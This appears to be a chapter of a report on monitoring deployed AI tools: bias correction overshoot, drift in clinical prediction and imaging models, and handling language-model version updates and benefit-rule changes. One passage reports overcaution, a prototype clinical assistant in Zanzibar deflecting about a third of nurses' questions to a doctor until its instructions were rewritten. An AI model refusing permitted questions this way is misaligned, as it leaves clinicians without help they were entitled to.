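Reweighting offsets a bias without removing its cause. Developers adjust the weights until the error rates match in their test data. Suppose an uncorrected model would wrongly flag 10% of non-Western applicants and 5% of Western ones in testing, and reweighting moves both rates to 7%, lowering the first by three points and raising the second by two. If the uncorrected rates among live applicants were 6% and 5%, the same shifts would produce 3% and 7%, reversing the bias. Real corrections don't shift rates this neatly, but they can overshoot in the same way.

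Selective labels are a good reason to expect such a difference in Amsterdam. The past investigations covered people somebody had already found suspicious, whereas in the pilot the model scored every application. Honest applicants who looked suspicious to a caseworker may have had unusual housing situations or incomplete paperwork, and are probably unrepresentative of honest applicants in general. Equal error rates among past suspects therefore did not guarantee equal rates among everyone who applied. The 2023 applicants may also have differed from those in the older records.

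The team's correction, which adjusted the weights of training cases by nationality, could have created the bias against women as a side effect. Changing a case's weight affects how the model treats anyone with similar features. If many of the Western applicants whose cases gained weight were women, the model would have started to treat features common among women as riskier. A test that only compared nationalities would have missed this.

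Chance may also have contributed. A pilot lasting a few months produces a limited number of wrong flags, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 between two groups of equal size would happen by chance about one time in five. The equal rates in the earlier test also had a margin of error, so the corrected model may never have been as balanced as it looked.

An agency can look for these problems before a model affects anyone by running it in silent mode. Meanwhile, caseworkers choose cases as before, and investigators check a random sample of all applications without knowing the scores. The agency can then compare wrongful flags by the model and by caseworkers among actual applicants, for every group it can identify, including groups it did not try to correct for.

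## Detecting drift in clinical prediction and imaging models

Amsterdam's correction worked on past investigations but failed within months on live applications. Clinical models face the same risk when hospitals start using them on patients, and conditions can keep changing for years afterwards. Anyone monitoring such a model needs to know whether its accuracy has changed, why, and whether the change matters to patients.

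### Four causes of drift

Data drift is a change in a model's inputs, which may happen when the model starts to receive data from different patients. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of software that analyses speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its developers train it on native English speakers from one region. When clinics across the country adopt it, it wrongly flags healthy people whose accents and dialects were missing from the training data.

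The illness may also become more or less common, which statisticians call label shift. This can make a fixed model look worse even if it scores patients the same way as before. The table shows a sepsis score with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity applied to 1,000 patients.

| Patients who develop sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 90 | 47% |
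| 50 (5%) | 40 | 95 | 30% |

An analyst who tracked only the positive predictive value would conclude that the score had become much worse.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a risk score to find veterans likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports how the same formula performed on more than 5 million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020. The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and by the end the score was wrongly flagging about 18,000 more people. Over the same period, the share of veterans who had one of these events fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the researchers counted the top 10% of scores as high-risk every year, fewer events meant more false alarms. The lower event rate explains nearly all of the decline in positive predictive value, since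 it alone would have cut the value to 14.4% if the score had kept catching 48.4% of events, as it did at the start.

Kolla and colleagues associate the drift with the COVID-19 pandemic. But the event rate had already dropped to 3.1% among veterans scored in December 2019, whose 90 days ended in March 2020, so something else probably contributed.

New treatments can cause concept drift, in which the same inputs come to predict a different outcome. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccines existed would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once vaccination was widespread. Prescribing habits can also shift gradually. *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning* describes records in which doctors prescribed one combination of blood pressure drugs more often over time and another less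 often.

The remaining cause of drift is a change in equipment or record-keeping. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a study by de Vries and colleagues in which a software update to mammography machines slightly altered the images. The recall rate of the AI model reading them tripled, though the model itself had not changed. A change in diagnosis codes can also cause drift, because some diseases are defined differently in the ninth and tenth editions of the International Classification of Diseases. MedTech Intelligence's *Trust in AI* notes that doctors may record fewer secondary diagnoses when appointments become shorter. A model that counts diagnoses would then rate the same patients as healthier.

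The remedy for drift depends on its cause. A change in prevalence may require only a new alert threshold, and a new laboratory kit only a conversion formula. A new treatment usually requires retraining the model on data from recent patients.

### Watching inputs or watching results

An analyst can check for drift by monitoring a model's inputs, such as patients' ages and blood test results, or the accuracy of its predictions. Accuracy is better evidence because it is what matters to patients, but inputs are available immediately, while outcomes can take months. A hospital knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis, so it can rely mainly on accuracy to monitor a sepsis model. For a model that predicts events over the next year, it needs to monitor the inputs as well.

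Clalit Health Services in Israel had a model of the second kind, which used 48 inputs to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care in the next year, so that nurses could contact those at highest risk. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, report that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in patients' results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. Investigators traced the shift to a new testing kit introduced that March. If Clalit had relied on comparing predictions with outcomes, it would have had to wait until March 2024 for a full year of outcomes after the switch.

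Clalit then simulated leaving the values uncorrected. After 18 months, predicted risk would have shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues argue that even small input changes could lead to clinically meaningful errors, but a change in risk from 20% to 20.1% would rarely affect whether a nurse calls. The case is good evidence that input monitoring can find a real change quickly, but weak evidence that this change would have harmed anyone. The same shift in a more important input could have had a much larger effect.

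Monitoring a model's inputs can miss some problems. If a new drug halves deaths from a disease, patients may arrive with the same ages and blood results as before, and only their outcomes will differ. But *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detectors on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged, and found that performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had changed. A hospital should therefore monitor both inputs and performance where it can. If final outcomes take a year, it can also compare predictions with admissions in the first month or two, as an earlier but less complete check.

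### Measuring a change in inputs

The population stability index is a common measure of input change. The analyst sorts patients into bands and compares the share in each band at validation with the share now. For each band, the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds the results across bands.

| Age | Share at validation | Share now | Change | ln(now ÷ validation) | Contribution |
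|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 50–69 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 and over | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 indicate little change and values above 0.25 indicate a large change. This change would therefore count as small, even though the share of patients over 70 has risen by half. It could still be a problem if the model is much less accurate for older people.

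The index can also rise by chance alone. If the validation set is large and nothing has really changed, the index averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of new patients. A clinic that sorts 100 new patients into ten bands each month would average about 0.09 with no real change.

False alarms are more common when a model has many inputs. If an analyst tests 48 inputs every month at the usual 5% significance level, on average two or three will seem to have changed even if none has. With data on millions of patients, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so Kolla and colleagues looked for inputs whose averages had moved by at least a tenth of a standard deviation.

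Tracking how old each input is also matters. Noori and colleagues describe an intensive care model at the University Hospital of Bern that predicts circulatory failure, partly from blood lactate. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model's predictions seem to have depended partly on frequent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor could easily have mistaken the falling score for recovery. The developers had looked for this effect before launch and found it minor, but their test had excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing.

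### Control charts and calibration checks

Once outcomes are available, the analyst needs to distinguish a real decline from chance variation. A control chart plots a measure such as sensitivity each month, with limits three standard errors above and below its normal value. If a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a month and its model normally catches 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), so the limits are 68% and 92%. If the true sensitivity fell to 72%, the monthly figure would drop below the lower limit in only about one month in six.

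A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting declines sooner. Each month the analyst subtracts the measured sensitivity from 80%, subtracts half a standard error (here 2 points) to allow for chance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot go below zero. If sensitivity measured 72% every month, the total would rise by 6 points a month and pass a warning level of four standard errors (16 points) in the third month.

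These charts need a reliable baseline. The Bern team used a CUSUM chart with the same multiples to track the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women, and the chart briefly crossed the warning level. Noori and colleagues think this was probably because each 18-day period contained few patients. The team had also estimated normal variation from only two of those periods, too few to set a dependable limit.

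Many hospitals track the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a cancer-care model that could stay in use only if its AUROC remained within 0.10 of its original value. Setting a limit in advance is sensible because people can find excuses for a decline later. But this limit is generous, since a model whose AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.70 would still pass after losing a third of its advantage over guessing.

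AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can remain steady while the predicted probabilities become badly wrong. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of acute kidney injury models in which this happened. A calibration check can detect the problem. If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of 12%, the expected number of events is 120. If only 90 occur, the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.75, and the model is overestimating risk.

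*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks of this kind on a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The records could miss readmissions at other hospitals, so a low ratio might be due to missing outcomes rather than an inaccurate model.

The overall ratio can also hide errors that affect only some patients. A model at Mount Sinai in New York overestimated the share of patients who would miss morning, afternoon and night appointments by 5 to 13 percentage points. But it underestimated the share who would miss evening appointments, predicting 31.7% when the actual figure was 58.5%. Evening appointments made up 0.07% of the total, so this error would barely have affected the overall ratio. The mix of visits was also different in the evening, when 42% were for women's health, compared with 6% at other times.

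### Monitoring without outcomes in Toronto

A hospital that lacks outcome data can monitor the model's predictions as well as its inputs. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested this approach on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. They then used a statistical test to check whether its predictions for recent patients differed from those for earlier patients by more than would be expected by chance.

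Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, it detected shifts when doctors ordered fewer tests for BNP and D-dimer, which help diagnose heart failure and blood clots. The model also became less accurate for some patients, with AUROC falling by 0.12 for those with respiratory diseases. How often doctors order a test can therefore matter more than which version of the test they use.

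Detection also depended on the length of the comparison period. The monitor found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with a moving 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A longer window would include more patients but could average out a short disruption.

Subasri and colleagues also report that retraining the model after each alarm worked better than retraining it on a fixed schedule. They report a gain of 0.44 AUROC over an unchanged model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing, although it had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses.

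Although the shift can be detected without outcomes, retraining still requires them. Because the researchers ran their simulations on old records, they could not test how many alarms would be worth investigating in a working hospital.

### Poor transfer and the Epic sepsis model

Poor accuracy at a new hospital is not necessarily drift, as Epic's sepsis model shows. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* concludes that Epic's prediction models generally did worse in outside studies than in the company's own. These results are evidence that the sepsis model transferred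 badly to some hospitals, but showing that it was getting worse would have required repeated tests at the same hospital.

The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which may have been part of the problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score may have partly reflected the doctor's own judgement. Epic addressed this in a second version, released in 2022, which each customer can also adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems.

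| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest and highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity, lowest and highest site | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version was better at every site, but its results still varied widely between sites. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could send them at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases. The researchers collected their data immediately after each launch, so an ageing model cannot explain these differences.

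The 60% figure leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model detected about 42% of all cases there. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025.

There is less evidence of change over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and during the pandemic. Kolla and colleagues write that a widely used sepsis model produced more alerts early in the pandemic. But hospitals were also treating sicker patients, so the increase does not necessarily mean the model had become less accurate.

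### Checking image readers against reports and other models

Radiologists write a report on each scan, so a hospital can compare an imaging model's output with the radiologist's conclusion. Until recently, people had to read thousands of reports to do this, but LLMs can now extract the conclusions.

In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used nine LLMs to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the skull on 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals. Each LLM read the radiologist's conclusion and recorded whether it described a bleed. Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the LLMs disagreed with the detector, and excluded 14% as too ambiguous to classify. On the rest, the best open model, Llama 3.3, had 85% sensitivity and 72% specificity. It would probably do better on ordinary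 reports, because the reviewed sample concentrated on difficult ones.

Some errors came from the prompt, which did not clearly exclude scalp swelling and bruising. The LLMs often reported these as bleeding inside the skull.

The choice of LLM also affected how accurate the detector seemed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the detector scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone provided the reference standard and 0.57 when the researchers used the majority answer from all nine models. As with LLM judges of clinical notes, switching the LLM could therefore look like a change in the detector.

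Flanders and colleagues also describe a larger study by Rohren and colleagues, who used GPT-4o on reports of 332,809 head scans from 37 radiology practices. The researchers checked 200 of the scans that the detector had flagged and found that GPT-4o had missed only one bleed described in a report. However, they drew this sample only from flagged scans, and errors on the other 96% could matter more. Suppose 500 of 10,000 scans show a bleed and a perfect detector finds all of them. If the LLM wrongly identifies a bleed in 1% of the other 9,500 reports, the detector will appear to have missed 95 bleeds, and its measured sensitivity will be 84%.

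In Flanders and colleagues' study, radiologists saw the detector's result before writing their reports, so they may sometimes have followed it when it was wrong. The comparison between the detector and the reports would then count a shared mistake as a correct result. To measure how often this happens, a hospital could have another radiologist read a random sample of scans without the AI output.

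Another approach compares the main image-reading model with other AI models. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, describe a system in which five separately built models examine each head scan and the radiologist sees how many agree with the main model. The system doesn't need the radiologist's report, so it can raise a warning while the radiologist is still looking at the scan.

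In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, these warnings were clearly useful when the main detector had reported a bleed, but less useful when it had not. Where bleeds are rare, almost all negative results are already correct, so the false alarms often outweighed the gains. The models also tended to fail on the same very subtle bleeds that radiologists find difficult, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

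Hospitals can also monitor the images for drift. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a system called CheXstray that combines scanner information, the model's predictions and image features into a single measure of drift. Such a monitor might detect a mammography software update before any radiologist's report revealed the problem.

### Changes that do no harm

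A model's inputs can change a great deal without making it less useful. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that predicts blood culture results. During the study, from October 2021 to September 2022, the hospital repeatedly changed its COVID-19 rules and treatment protocols, and 328 of the patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data. The model's AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with the original tests, and no measure crossed its control limits.

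Even a real change in calibration may not affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury over four years. The delirium and sepsis models' calibration shifted, but the researchers found no loss of clinical usefulness when they weighed correct alerts against false ones. For example, if doctors act on any predicted risk above 20%, they will act whether a patient's predicted risk is 45% or 55%.

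An analyst can judge whether an input change matters by running the model with both the original and the corrected values, as Clalit did. The most useful result is the number of patients who cross the threshold for action. If a new laboratory kit changes thousands of scores slightly but moves only three patients across the threshold, the correction can wait for the next scheduled update.

Some harmful changes are temporary. At Mount Sinai, the share of patients who missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points during severe weather, and the AUROC of the model that predicts attendance fell by up to 0.084 from its usual 0.646. Retraining the model on data from a snowstorm would probably make it worse on ordinary days. Staff could instead ignore its predictions until the weather improves.

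### When a successful warning looks like an error

A useful model can appear inaccurate because people act on its predictions. The table below shows the same sepsis score applied to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. In the second column, doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 40 cases.

| | Nobody responds | Doctors prevent 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 | 40 |
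| Flagged patients who do not | 90 | 130 |
| Unflagged patients who develop sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The score flagged the same people both times, but its measured accuracy is much worse when flagging them helps prevent sepsis. If the model was initially well calibrated, the ratio of observed to expected events also falls from 1 to 0.6. An analyst might conclude that the model had drifted and retrain it on the new records. The model would then learn that patients like the 40 who avoided sepsis are at low risk, and it might stop flagging them.

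*Deploying clinical machine learning?* (2021) warns about this kind of feedback, in which a model affects care and the results become training data for later models. Alerts can also distort accuracy in the opposite direction. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if organ function had worsened and staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both could therefore help make a borderline patient count as a sepsis case. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four health systems, so probably neither effect was very large there, though the two could have partly cancelled each other out.

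In Bern, the model's alarms may have influenced its own inputs. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of similar periods without an alarm. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently.

When a predicted event doesn't happen, the cleanest way to tell whether doctors prevented it or the model was wrong is to withhold alerts at random. The Bern model is part of a trial in which intensive care units alternate between periods with and without alerts. If such a model keeps running silently during the periods without alerts, researchers can measure its accuracy on patients whose care it did not influence. Withholding alerts is ethical only while doctors are unsure whether the alerts help.

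Once a hospital is confident that alerts save lives, it needs other evidence. It can check whether flagged patients received treatment and whether independent doctors think they needed it. It can also compare outcomes for patients whose doctors responded to the alert with outcomes for those whose doctors did not, although doctors may respond faster to sicker patients.

Evaluators should not assume that every false alarm was an event that staff prevented. Mount Sinai's attendance model overestimated missed appointments by about 10 percentage points whether or not staff had recorded a reminder call, so successful calls probably do not explain the error.

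### Whether most models get worse

Flanders and colleagues write that studies indicate "over 90% of AI models can experience temporal performance degradation". The two works they cite are a guide to evaluation methods and a study by Vela and colleagues (2022), which tested standard types of model on datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. The study is good evidence that models tend to lose accuracy over time, but it did not measure what share of hospital tools have lost accuracy, or how much they have lost.

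Tzanis and Klontzas (2025), in *ReclAIm*, report declines in eight of 18 medical imaging models, counting any fall of more than 5% in at least one measure. Only two of the declines came from a dataset that compared earlier scans with later ones. The other six came from the remaining four datasets, which the researchers split at random, so the passage of time cannot explain them. One of those six models went from detecting 92% of one class of scans to 17.5%. As Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge, these experiments mainly test whether their software responds to a change in the numbers.

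Studies that follow clinical models over time have mixed results. Guan and colleagues describe models for predicting deaths in Maryland hospitals that remained effective for more than a year, then gradually declined. They also cite strong evidence that models of cardiac surgery risk became less accurate on UK data from 2012 to 2019. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in the Veterans Affairs score between 2016 and 2018, but found some between 2019 and 2020. The blood culture tool was stable for a year.

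Most of these studies used research datasets, which may be tidier than live hospital data. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a dramatic decline than stable performance. Many models will probably need recalibration eventually, but there is no good estimate of how many become harmful or how quickly. A hospital therefore cannot conclude from a general percentage that its own model has failed, and one stable year is not enough reason to stop checking.

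## Handling software updates, rule changes and replaced language models

An AI tool can get worse when its software or the rules it relies on change, as well as when patients and hospitals change. A scribe vendor may switch to a new language model and keep the product's name. Someone may reword the instructions that tell the model how to write a note. A hospital may move to a record system that stores allergies in a different field, while a summary tool keeps reading the old field, which is now empty. And when a legislature changes who can get food assistance, a chatbot that hasn't been updated will start giving wrong answers.

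Even a small edit to an assistant's instructions can have a large effect. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype assistant that answers clinical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. In tests, it avoided about a third of the questions by telling the user to see a doctor. Ren kept the same model but rewrote its instructions, telling it among other things that the user was a clinician. The figure fell to about 3%, with almost no increase in unsafe answers. A careless edit of the same length could have made the answers much worse.

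### How answers change with the model

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an early example from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's computer code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% in three months, although the version name stayed the same.

In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the transcripts of 321 follow-up calls from a heart disease trial and asked five questions about each, such as whether the patient had died or gone into hospital. They did this on three dates and compared the answers with those of trained staff.

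| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with staff | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement dipped, then returned almost to its starting level. But by the end, the share of true "yes" answers that GPT-4 missed had more than doubled, from 3.9% to 8.3%, while false alarms had become much rarer. Anyone tracking only overall agreement would have missed both changes. The researchers were promoting their own model, but that gives them no obvious reason to distort a comparison of GPT-4 with itself.

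Other studies have found that chatbot answers both improved and worsened over time. Between April 2024 and March 2025, Gemini changed its answer in seven of 12 thyroid-care scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four, according to *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*. Some of the new answers were closer to the guidelines and some were further away. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, ChatGPT's score on 51 yes/no questions rose from 47 to 50 over 180 days, but its multiple-choice score ended lower than it started.

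Exam results are more reassuring. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* (Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4's score on UK medical exam questions rose from 88.0% to 93.7% between June 2023 and December 2024, for reasons the study could not establish. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) reports stable scores on the Chinese medical licensing exam after upgrades to DeepSeek and ChatGPT. However, a score can stay stable even when many answers change, if the gains and losses cancel out.

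*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), the largest study of real use, is harder to interpret. It used an LLM judge to rate 15,555 health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share rated high-risk rose with each model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The advice may have become less safe for a time, or people may have begun to ask riskier questions or have longer conversations. The study scored each conversation by its worst message, so longer ones had more chances to score badly.

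Nobody seems to have published a similar before-and-after test of a US benefits chatbot. The nearest evidence is from Australia, where *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on current rules for subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination and other areas of practice. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 (83.2% compared with 72.8%), but Qwen 3.8 Max scored lower than Qwen 3.7 Max (57.4% compared with 64.7%). With about 137 scored questions, either gap could be partly due to chance, but a buyer cannot assume that a newer model will be more accurate about the rules.

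### Knowing which version is running

Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes they audited. They collected 121 notes in June 2026 and the other 444 in August, and could not tell whether the software had changed in between.

A clinic in this position does not know whether last spring's audit applies to today's product. If errors double, it will struggle to tell whether an update or a change in its patients caused the increase. If the vendor admits that one release mixed up doses, the clinic cannot identify the notes that release generated.

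A version record should cover everything that can affect the output. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, which proposes checks for AI-written dietary advice, lists the model and its version, the instructions, the settings, the sources the software searches and any human edits. A clinic that uses an AI scribe should also record the speech recognition software and the note template. The imaging platform that Kadoury and colleagues describe stores the model version with every output, so staff can trace a bad result to the release that produced it.

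Companies that build products on someone else's language model can often choose between a fixed version and a general name whose underlying model can change. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts the fixed version "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" with the general name "gpt-4o". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine model suppliers it examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek used one name for ten releases over 19 months.

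Fixing the model version helps a great deal, but other parts of the service can still change. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can behave differently on each. Abraham and Bucknall also found no supplier that let outsiders confirm they were using the model covered by its published safety evaluation.

If a vendor gives no version number, the clinic can play the same few recordings to the scribe every week and save the notes it produces with their dates. A sudden change in the notes would suggest an update but would not show what the vendor had changed.

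### Testing a new version before everyone uses it

The first test is to run the new version on fixed cases with known answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of important tasks and past failures, which the software reruns whenever the model, instructions, search method or stored documents change. Reviewers should compare facts, such as doses and deadlines, rather than wording, which will nearly always differ.

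The average score is not enough. The table shows how two versions of a chatbot might do on 300 questions.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 256 | 14 | 270 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

The new version is better overall, with 92% right instead of 90%, but it gets 14 questions wrong that the old one got right. Staff may have learned to rely on the chatbot for those questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call such cases negative flips. On one set of coding problems, the older models had solved between 121 and 296, and each update caused failures on between 17 and 40 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal, such as low confidence, to predict which answers would flip, but none worked best for every task and every update.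 They tested small models on general problems, so the rates may not apply to a hospital's software. For now, there is no good substitute for running the test cases on the new version.

As in tests for bias, some changes are due to chance, so testers should also run the old version twice. When Epstein ran one model twice, eight of 284 answers differed.

*RADE* (2026) proposes a quicker check that counts the cases where the type of outcome changes, such as when the chatbot answers a question it used to refer to a caseworker. This can reveal an unannounced policy change, but it misses any case where the chatbot still answers and gives a different income limit.

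Fixed cases cannot catch problems that nobody thought to include, so the next step is to run the new version in silent mode while staff keep using the old one. Two versions of a scribe can draft notes from the same visit, and reviewers can then read the pairs that differ on a drug, dose or diagnosis. This would probably reveal problems such as the new version failing on telephone calls or being unable to read a field in the updated record system. Errors that both versions make will go unnoticed, but those do not affect the choice between them. Silent mode works less well for chatbots because the user's second message depends on the first answer. Only the first replies are strictly comparable. Silent mode also does not test how people will respond to the new output.

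To see how an update affects users' work, the organisation can release the new version to a few randomly chosen users and compare them with colleagues who still have the old one. The comparison may show that doctors now spend longer editing AI-drafted notes, or that they have stopped editing them because the notes read so well. Like a small audit, this kind of trial is poor at finding rare errors. A trial of 1,000 notes would probably miss a dangerous mistake that occurs in one note in 2,000.

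The organisation therefore needs a way to restore the old version. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a documented approval, an audit trail and a rollback plan. Rollback limits only future harm, so staff still have to find and correct the notes that the faulty version produced. Rolling back can also create new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which studied language models that judge search results, found that reverting a successful upgrade can lose more correct answers than the upgrade did.

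The old version may also be unavailable. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A hospital should find out such dates in advance and be ready to work without the tool. An agency should also store its policy text separately from the software, or undoing a bad update could bring back last year's eligibility rules.

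### When an eligibility rule changes

Language models often give outdated rules. One of Epstein's questions was about a vaccine recommendation that had recently changed, and 25 of the 28 models gave the earlier version. When Epstein supplied the text of the current rule, all 28 answered correctly. Across the whole test, supplying the right text fixed 86% of the failures. Epstein did not test supplying outdated text, but models that follow a current passage so readily would probably follow an old one too.

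An agency would have to trace changes like those in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, signed in July 2025, through its software. The act brought the largest expansion of SNAP work requirements for able-bodied adults since 1996, and the Congressional Budget Office projected that 2.4 million people would lose benefits in an average month, according to *Screening Out the Needy* (2026).

A state agency with a SNAP chatbot would begin by recording who the rule change affects, where, and from what date. The signing date alone is not enough because a rule may take effect at different times for new applicants and current recipients. The agency would need to record the location because rules can also vary by county. The government suspended the earlier work rules during the Great Recession and brought them back county by county, so the same statement could be correct in only some counties.

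The agency would then look for stored passages that depend on the rule. A search for "work requirement" would find some, but others may say "able-bodied adults" or only give an age. In the 2010s the strictest rules stopped applying at 50, so an old leaflet might say only that people over 50 need not worry. The search should also cover translations, letter templates and the chatbot's instructions. Staff should take outdated passages out of general use, since the chatbot might otherwise retrieve the old and new rules together. They should keep dated copies, however, because an appeal about an earlier month may depend on the rule in force then.

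The agency next reviews its test questions. Suppose 24 of the 300 involve work rules, and policy experts decide that nine of the answers have changed. If the chatbot still gives the old answer to six of those nine and gets everything else right, it will score 98% overall while failing two thirds of the questions that matter most that month. The other 15 work-rule questions are also worth rerunning, to check that the chatbot has not started applying the new rule to people it does not cover.

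If nobody updates the answer key after a law changes, a chatbot that applies the old law will score 100% and one that applies the new law will score 97%. Epstein had a similar problem with a question about rheumatic fever. He took the answer from a 2017 review, but Australia's guideline had changed in 2020, so 19 models were marked wrong for giving the current answer. Epstein has a program that checks whether each quoted sentence is still in its source, but an old review can still contain a sentence that a new guideline has made outdated. Someone also has to follow announcements from the bodies that make the rules.

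Last, the agency would check the chatbot's past answers on the subject, both those given since the change took effect and earlier ones about months after that date. If the chatbot logs the passages it used, staff can start with answers based on the outdated passages, then search the remaining conversations for answers the model gave from memory. They should first contact people who were wrongly told they were exempt, because they could lose their food assistance for missing a requirement they did not know applied to them.

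### Getting future changes approved in advance

Makers of medical devices must also work out whether a regulator has to review the product again after each change. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain future changes approved in advance. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, such a plan sets out the intended changes, how the maker will validate them and how it will reverse any that make the device worse.

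The maker of a sepsis score might, for example, plan to retrain it every year on recent patients, keeping the same inputs and purpose. The plan could allow each new version only if sensitivity on a fixed set of cases stays above an agreed level, overall and for each main group of patients. Extending the score to children, or replacing the model with a language model that reads doctors' notes, would fall outside the plan and need a fresh review. A benefits chatbot is not a medical device, but an agency could write similar terms into its contract with the vendor.

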